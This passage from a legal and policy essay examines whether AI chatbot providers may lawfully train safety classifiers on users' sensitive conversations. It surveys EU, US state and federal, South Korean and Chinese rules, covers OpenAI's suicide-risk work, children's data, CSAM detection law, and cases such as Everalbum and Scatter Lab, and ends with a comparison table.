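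Whether a conversation counts as data about an offence probably depends on what the provider does with it. The label "chemical weapons" on a masked request describes a kind of text. The same request linked to an account, with a reviewer's note that the user seems to be preparing an attack, looks much more like data about an offence. The provider may need that note to close the account or alert the police, but not to train a classifier. It could reduce the legal risk by keeping investigation files away from the training team and passing on only the text and the category of harm.

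If Article 10 applies, the provider has to find a law that authorises the training. In the UK it could cite a condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, but only if asking for consent would defeat the purpose and a substantial public interest makes the use necessary. EU law has no obvious equivalent. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, but this general duty hardly amounts to permission to keep files on suspected offenders. Anthropic's weapons classifiers avoid most of this difficulty because they were trained on invented examples.

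### OpenAI's work on suicide and psychosis

When a provider uses conversations that show signs of suicide risk or psychosis, many people can be affected. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change considerably.

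OpenAI first defined the problem, then measured it using tests, real conversations and user research. Its experts wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and the company trained the model to follow them. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, checked the guides or rated different models' replies. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to avoid confirming delusions, to respond with empathy and to point people towards human help.

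It then compared the updated GPT-5 with earlier models in three ways:

| Topic | Fall in unwanted replies in recent ChatGPT traffic | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Replies passing an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

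The clinicians' ratings are the most convincing evidence because people outside OpenAI examined more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They also show the smallest improvement, although the comparison was with an older model. The automated tests measure how well replies follow the company's own guides, so a mistake in a guide would cause bad replies to score well. None of the three measures shows whether the risk of harm fell.

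Later models continued to improve on OpenAI's tests. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 scored 0.684 for conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.915 a month later. Scores for self-harm rose only from 0.937 to 0.963. These tests aren't directly comparable with the October ones.

In its October announcement, OpenAI mentioned real conversations as a source for understanding risks, but didn't say whether it had excluded people who had turned training off, whether the prompts that clinicians answered came from users, or whether it had asked anyone for explicit consent. OpenAI may have trained only on prompts written by experts and used real conversations just for measurement. That would still be a use of health data, because the 0.15% estimate required a system to examine people's messages for signs of suicidal intent.

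By the Belgian authority's reasoning, OpenAI would have needed explicit consent to train on such messages from European users. Measuring how often they occur is easier to defend than training on them, because the result describes a population and needn't affect anyone's account. A provider that publishes figures like these could easily add a paragraph saying whose conversations it used and what those people had agreed to, so that readers could judge whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

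### Children's conversations

Children confide in chatbots too, and they may not understand what happens to their words. SOMI's *When AI Becomes Your Child’s Best Friend* cites a Dutch survey of about 1,100 people aged 16 to 34, in which 51% of those who used AI sometimes shared personal information with a chatbot. The survey also found that 23% sometimes shared more with a chatbot than with the person closest to them. Most respondents were adults, so the survey is only a rough guide to what a thirteen-year-old might do.

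When an online service relies on consent, the GDPR sets the minimum age for giving it at 16, but countries can lower this to 13. Belgium chose 13, France 15 and Germany 16. Below the national age, a parent must agree. These limits don't apply when a company relies on legitimate interest, but it must give extra weight to children's interests. The Cologne court doubted that Snap could pass that test, partly because people can use Snapchat from the age of 13.

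Parental consent works badly for the most sensitive conversations. A fourteen-year-old who tells a chatbot about violence at home can't safely ask a violent parent to approve training on the message. Counselling services offered directly to children raise a similar problem, and the GDPR's preamble advises against requiring parental consent for them. A chatbot should help the child and leave the conversation out of training. The preamble's advice should not be used to justify training on children's messages without anyone's consent.

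OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from age 13, with a parent's permission if they are under 18, while Anthropic requires Claude users to be adults. King and her colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that Anthropic didn't verify users' ages, that Google would train on teenagers' data if they opted in, and that Microsoft collected data from under-18s but didn't use it to build language models.

A provider can exclude children's chats from training only if it knows which users are children. SAICC's *The risks of AI companion chatbots* reports that minors widely use companion chatbots, which often produce explicit content without any effective age check. In July 2026 Italy's regulator penalised the company behind Character.AI for failing to keep minors out, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Penalizes Character.AI Owner Over Child Safety and Privacy Controls* (2026). The law firm Ashurst says the UK regulator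 fined Reddit £14.47 million, and the owner of the image site Imgur nearly £250,000, over weak age checks. None of these penalties was for training on children's chats, but a company with weak age checks can't guarantee that it excludes those chats.

OpenAI now estimates users' ages from their behaviour and account details. This is intrusive too, and the estimates will sometimes be wrong. When choosing training data, however, the provider can exclude anyone who might be a child. Suppose that 50,000 out of a million users are under 18. A system that catches 90% of them would leave 5,000 children in the training data. Lowering the threshold so that the system catches 99% would leave only 500, though it might also exclude a fifth of the adults. Those 190,000 adults would be infuriated if the mistake blocked features they had paid for, but most of them would never notice that their conversations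 were missing from a training set.

Leaving teenagers' conversations out of training could make a crisis classifier less reliable, because teenagers have their own ways of talking about self-harm, and a system trained only on adults' conversations may miss them. People who run youth helplines could write examples in that language, and teenagers could help check whether the examples sound right. Developers could then test the classifier on real chats from older teenagers who had explicitly agreed, with a parent's consent where the law requires it.

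Children's chats that are left out of training are still at risk if the company keeps the logs. Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026, holds a vast collection of sensitive conversations, some of them with very young users. Phillips warns in *The Ticker Tape* that someone could buy or license this data. Providers can prevent the sale of children's conversations by deleting them promptly.

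### Why developers can't keep sexual abuse material

Keeping sexual abuse images of children is usually a crime, even for a company that wants to detect them, which sets these images apart from all other safety data. EU countries must punish people who knowingly acquire or possess such material. In the UK, it is an offence to possess the images or to make copies of them, and courts treat downloading as making a copy. A developer who gathered flagged uploads into an ordinary training set would repeatedly copy the images and show them to more people, and each copy would harm the child again.

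US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police. OpenAI sent it 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period a year earlier. Providers must preserve the reported material for one year. Since 2024 they may keep it longer, but only to reduce its spread or prevent exploitation. The rule is about preserving evidence securely, with few people able to see it. A company would be rash to treat it as permission to build a dataset without clear legal approval, although it might argue that training a detector serves the permitted purposes.

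Developers therefore detect known images without storing them. Organisations that may lawfully hold the material convert each image into a hash, a short code that identifies it, and share the hashes. A provider computes the hash of each upload and checks it against the shared list. New images are not on the list, so providers also need classifiers. They can send images to a detector trained by an authorised organisation, or combine a model that estimates age with one that recognises sexual content, both trained on lawful images.

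The same caution applies to checking old datasets. In 2023 David Thiel of Stanford examined LAION-5B, a public list of billions of image links that developers had used to train image generators. He found 3,226 entries that he suspected led to child sexual abuse material. He relied largely on hashes instead of collecting the pictures, and had a Canadian child protection organisation confirm the results.

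Testing is also legally risky, because finding out whether a model will produce abuse images means trying to make it do so, and succeeding could be a crime. In November 2025 the UK government announced a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to run such tests. US law gives testers much less protection. It provides a defence for people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them, which would be useless for systematic testing.

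Most chatbot conversations are text, and laws on text vary more between countries than laws on images. British laws on indecent images don't cover a written story, but it is an offence to possess an item containing advice on how to abuse children sexually, unless the person has a legitimate reason or another defence. A log in which a chatbot gave such advice might count as such an item. In Canada, some written material counts as child pornography. Examples invented by a model may also be illegal.

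A developer can usually train a chatbot to refuse using brief requests paired with firm refusals, without detailed accounts of abuse. Detecting grooming is harder, because an adult's early messages to a child can look friendly and the warning signs emerge gradually. Police forces and child protection organisations already hold real examples. A provider could send them its classifier to test and receive only the scores, so the conversations stay with the people authorised to keep them.

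## The law in the United States and Asia

The United States has no general privacy statute comparable to the GDPR. Its federal health privacy law applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't protect a message that Nora sends to a consumer chatbot. A US provider can train on that message without first establishing a legal ground, unless a state law requires one, but the provider can't mislead her about what it does.

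### Broken promises and changed terms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a provider told Nora that turning training off would keep her chats out of its models, but then trained a classifier on them, the FTC could bring a deception case.

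A safety exception is harder to challenge because the provider has disclosed it. But the FTC has long held that small print doesn't correct a misleading headline. That could count against Anthropic, whose August 2025 announcement didn't mention its exception for flagged conversations. No FTC case appears to have tested an announcement that leaves out an exception disclosed elsewhere.

The FTC also acts against companies that collect data under one set of terms and then quietly loosen them. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold a reading programme for children. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its policy and applied the change to information it already held. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training could be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic announced its 2025 change openly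 and limited it to new or resumed chats, which avoids most of this problem.

### FTC orders to delete models

If a company trains a model on data it shouldn't have used, the FTC can seek the model's deletion. Its best-known such case involved Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition for all mobile users outside three US states and the European Union, and gave them no way to turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition software for other businesses.

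The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos from closed accounts, and also the models it had built from users' uploads. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) quote the order's definition, which covers any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using the biometric information at issue.

The words "in part" make this a severe remedy. Suppose a provider trained a classifier on 60,000 conversations, 300 of them from people who had opted out. An equivalent order for chat logs would require the provider to delete the whole classifier because of 0.5% of the examples, even if nobody could extract anything from it. The provider could then train a replacement on the other 59,700 conversations.

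Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the remedy to making companies give up money they earned through deceptive marketing. A 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data, although Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) describes earlier orders as letting companies keep their algorithms.

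Everalbum paid no fine under its settlement with the FTC, but from then on it had to get people's explicit permission before using their biometric data to create algorithms. MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms* reports that the company also had to file a compliance report after a year, and that the FTC said the report would be public.

The 2023 Alexa case is closer to a dispute about chatbot logs. Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and didn't always delete them when parents asked. The FTC said the company also ignored some adults' deletion requests and kept using their information for its algorithms. In its advice to businesses, the FTC pointed out that children's recordings were valuable training data because children speak differently from adults. Willkie's *Amazon settles COPPA Rule and FTC Act violations* (2023)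 identifies the legal grounds as a federal law that protects children under 13 online and the general ban on deception.

Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to delete inactive child accounts, along with certain voice recordings and location data. EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* quotes a ban on using information covered by deletion requests "for the creation or improvement of any data product". The ban would stop Amazon from training a new speech model on those recordings. But the FTC did not list existing models among the things Amazon had to delete, so the company apparently kept any models it had already trained on them.

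A settlement announced the same day did require Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Ring's employees and contractors had watched customers' private videos, partly to label them for training, and the company had relied on a general clause about improving and developing its products. The two settlements may differ because Ring never had proper permission for this use, whereas Amazon's main fault was keeping recordings too long. A chatbot company that lets contractors read conversations under a vague clause has more reason to worry about the Ring case than the Amazon one.

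The FTC's amended children's privacy rules forbid companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, and most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. The agency has also said that a company needs separate parental consent before giving a child's data to another company to train AI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain, among other things, how they use personal information from conversations.

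In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, because it said the order burdened innovation. The cancellation suggests that the FTC would now want a plainly broken promise or evidence of real harm before it acts. But the order concerned fake reviews, so cancelling it doesn't show that the agency has stopped ordering companies to delete models. The FTC doesn't appear to have ordered any chatbot provider to delete a model because of users' conversations.

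### California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents the right to see, correct and delete the personal information that larger companies hold about them. They can also stop companies from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. But the Act gives them no general right to stop a company from training its own models on their chats. The company's use of personal information must still be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose that users would expect or that is compatible with what the company told them.

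Nora also has a right to limit how the provider uses her sensitive information, which includes health information that a company collects and analyses. She can tell the provider to use it only for what an average user would expect from the service and for certain permitted purposes. These include resisting malicious or illegal actions against the company, protecting people's physical safety, and maintaining or improving the quality and safety of the service.

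Her refusal therefore does not prevent most safety training. A provider could present a misuse classifier as protection against malicious actions and a crisis classifier as protection of physical safety. It could even argue that ordinary chatbot training improves the service. It would still have to show that the use was necessary and proportionate, which would again be difficult for weapons classifiers.

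The right to delete has a similar exception for security and covers only information that the company collected from the person making the request. If Daniel lived in California, he could ask what the provider held about him but couldn't require it to delete what Nora had written.

Since January 2025, an AI system that can output personal information can count as containing it under the Act. A chatbot that could reproduce Nora's message might therefore fall within her right to deletion, though it is unclear what the company would then have to do to the model. A classifier that returns only a score probably wouldn't fall within that right.

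Another Californian law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity. Users may therefore learn less about the training data of these systems, which are the most likely to have been trained on flagged conversations.

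### Washington's health data law

Washington State protects Nora much better. Its My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most companies since March 2024, covers information that can reasonably be linked to a person and reveals their physical or mental health, including facts that an algorithm infers. A company needs consent to collect such information unless it needs the information to provide something the person has requested, and the Act defines "collect" to include any processing.

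Because Nora asked for help, the provider may process her message to answer it. Training a classifier on the message afterwards would need her consent to that purpose. A company can't get this consent through general terms or a misleading screen, so a training setting that is on by default isn't enough. The Act also protects Daniel's health information, which creates the same problem as in Europe.

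Companies may use health data without consent to prevent or respond to fraud, harassment, malicious activity and anything illegal under state or federal law. A classifier that detects attempts to build weapons could fit this exception, but a crisis classifier couldn't, because a person who discloses self-harm is doing nothing malicious or illegal.

The Act's right to deletion extends to backups and to other companies that received the data, but the Act doesn't address trained models. People can sue under the state's consumer protection law if they can show injury to their business or property. Such an injury would be hard to show for someone whose only complaint is that a model learned from a private message.

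### Rulings on wiretapping claims

Some people have sued under much older wiretapping laws. California's law dates from 1967 and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. It mainly targets outsiders who listen to other people's conversations, but OpenAI or Anthropic is a party to the conversation when its chatbot answers a user directly. The claims that courts have allowed to proceed involve a business, its customer and an outside AI company.

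In 2024 a federal court in San Diego let a claim proceed over the text chat service on the website of the exercise bike company Peloton. An outside company, Drift, supplied the software and allegedly used the conversations for its own purposes. In February 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let callers sue Google over an AI tool that businesses used on customer service calls. The judge held that, at that stage, the callers only had to allege that Google was capable of using the calls to train its own models, not that it had done so. In August 2025 another judge there let a similar claim proceed against ConverseNow, whose software takes restaurant orders by phone.

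None of these rulings found that the companies had broken the law. They matter most to someone who confides in a chatbot, for example on a clinic's website, without realising that another company runs it and may want to use the conversation for training.

### Scatter Lab and Iruda

More than a year before ChatGPT was released, South Korea penalised the company Scatter Lab for training a chatbot on private conversations. Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed people's messages to tell them about their relationships. Users supplied their conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's most popular messaging app. Scatter Lab then used these conversations to develop Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student.

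According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, or nearly 16,000 messages each, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. The other people in those conversations had presumably not agreed to any use of their messages.

Iruda selected each reply from Scatter Lab's store of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. A stranger could therefore receive a real woman's words, and users reported replies containing names and addresses. This exposed people far more directly than memorisation usually does, because the company had deliberately kept the original text for reuse.

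Iruda attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. After complaints about its racist, homophobic and ableist replies, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened an investigation on 12 January 2021. The commission found another leak on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The models that Scatter Lab had posted there included 1,431 real messages, which revealed 22 first names, 34 locations, and people's gender and relationships.

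Scatter Lab claimed that users had consented by accepting terms that mentioned "new service development" when they logged in to the two apps. The PIPC held that this wasn't explicit consent. Users couldn't anticipate from that phrase that their KakaoTalk messages would be used to develop and run Iruda, so Scatter Lab had gone beyond the purpose it had collected them for. By the same reasoning, a clause about "AI safety research" would be a weak basis for training on Nora's message.

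On 28 April 2021 the PIPC announced penalties against Scatter Lab of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, or about 15 US cents for each user whose messages the company had taken. The total consisted of a 55.5 million won fine and a further penalty of 47.8 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The PIPC ordered the company to correct its practices. Scatter Lab was also accused of collecting data from more than 200,000 children under 14 without parental consent.

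Some users later won far more in court. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court found that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear, meaningful consent. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that the training was scientific research and so needed no consent. A developer of safety classifiers might make the same arguments.

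The court awarded between 100,000 won ($73) and 400,000 won per person. If all 600,000 users received the minimum, Scatter Lab would owe 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the PIPC's penalty. The company appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

### South Korea's newer rules and orders

South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, issued guidelines on generative AI on 6 August 2025. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, they divide the work into four phases, from setting objectives to deploying and managing the system. GRC Report's *South Korea’s Privacy Regulator Steps In to Bring Order* explains that they also link legal grounds to the type of model. A company that uses another firm's model as a service faces different questions from one that trains its own. According to Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal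 Information for Generative AI Development*, the PIPC wanted companies to have more certainty before they launched a service.

Under the Korean statute, a company can sometimes reuse data without new consent for a purpose reasonably related to the original one. The factors include whether people could foresee the reuse, whether it would unfairly harm them, and whether the company has protected the data. Improving the chatbot that Nora used might qualify. Building a separate product would be harder to justify, as the Scatter Lab case showed. Health data generally requires separate consent.

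The regulator seems to accept an opt-out for ordinary prompts. In April 2025 it found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had given users no way to refuse training on what they typed. DeepSeek added an opt-out during the investigation.

The PIPC has also ordered a company to destroy a model. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service, had sent data on about 40 million people to the Singapore arm of the payment company Alipay without proper consent. Alipay used data from Kakao Pay to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money for their purchases. PIPC (2025) described destroying the model as a way to address the root cause of the violations. This precedent should concern chatbot providers, because a scoring model is technically much closer to a safety classifier than Iruda was.

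In June 2026 a Seoul court upheld Kakao Pay's fine of about 6 billion won. The judges agreed that users hadn't consented, according to *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026). The ruling covered Kakao Pay's penalties but not the order to destroy Alipay's model.

New guidelines from Singapore's regulator in July 2026 cover both web scraping and the reuse of data that users originally provided for purposes other than generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026).

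### China's general rules

China's national safety standard for generative AI took effect on 1 November 2025. According to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), providers must get consent before training on personal information. For sensitive information they need separate consent, which means agreement to that particular use rather than to a whole set of terms. The standard requires this consent from "each corresponding individual", which, read literally, includes Daniel.

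Users must also be able to turn off training on what they type. If the control is a menu option, it should take no more than four clicks to reach from the main screen, and the provider must tell users about it prominently. The opt-out provision has no exception for safety training, so a clause like Anthropic's would be hard to reconcile with it. Assessors check compliance by looking for authorisation records for at least 10% of the user inputs in the training data, or at least 1,000 items.

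According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on users' data by default and let them opt out. This is hard to reconcile with the consent requirement unless accepting the terms counts as consent. CSET doubts whether China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while its AI companies compete so intensely.

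The standard directs providers to label data for safety and suggests fine-tuning their models on it. A second person must check each label, which should catch mistakes but may mean that two strangers read a message like Nora's. "Safety" also includes political control, as the standard's list of 31 risks begins with inciting people to subvert state power. Providers must suspend or otherwise restrict users who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" content. A user's conversation could therefore help train a classifier used to silence other people's political speech.

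### China's rules for companion chatbots

China adopted separate rules for human-like companion services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the rules exclude customer service, work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve such interaction. The rules would cover Nora if she confided in a virtual companion, but perhaps not if she typed the same words into a general assistant.

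City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation of the final text. Under Article 16, a provider can't train on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information without the user's separate consent, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The December 2025 draft had applied this requirement to interaction data generally, and Geopolitechs warned that this would make such data almost impossible for developers to obtain. The final version gives developers more freedom to use ordinary chats but still requires separate consent for sensitive disclosures such as a confession of self-harm.

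The same rules require providers to recognise when a user is in danger. If someone clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must offer help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore need good crisis classifiers but can't freely train them on crisis conversations. They can ask users for separate consent or generate synthetic examples, which the rules allow if the provider assesses the safety of those examples.

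Companion services also need parental consent to process the personal information of children under 14, and must let users copy and delete their chat histories. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum doubles if the breach harms someone's life or health. Fines under China's general personal information law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. Authorities can order a company to stop providing a companion service, but the companion rules don't mention destroying a trained model.

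The table compares the main rules for an adult's conversation with a consumer chatbot.

| Place | Ground required for training | Right to refuse | Sensitive data | Remedy against a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Usually legitimate interest | Right to object, with exceptions | Explicit consent or another exception | Regulators can order deletion |
| US federal law | None in general, but the company must not mislead users | Whatever the company promises | No general rule for chatbots | The FTC has obtained deletion in other cases |
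| California | A proportionate purpose that users expect or that is compatible with what they were told | No general right to refuse training | Right to limit use, with broad safety exceptions | Unsettled |
| Washington State | Consent, for health data | Yes, for health data | Consent, with an exception for malicious or illegal activity | Not addressed in the health data law |
| South Korea | Consent, or a related purpose that users could foresee | The regulator pressed DeepSeek to offer an opt-out | Generally separate consent | The regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model |
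| China | Consent, though companies usually train by default | Opt-out within about four clicks | Separate consent | No specific remedy in the companion rules |
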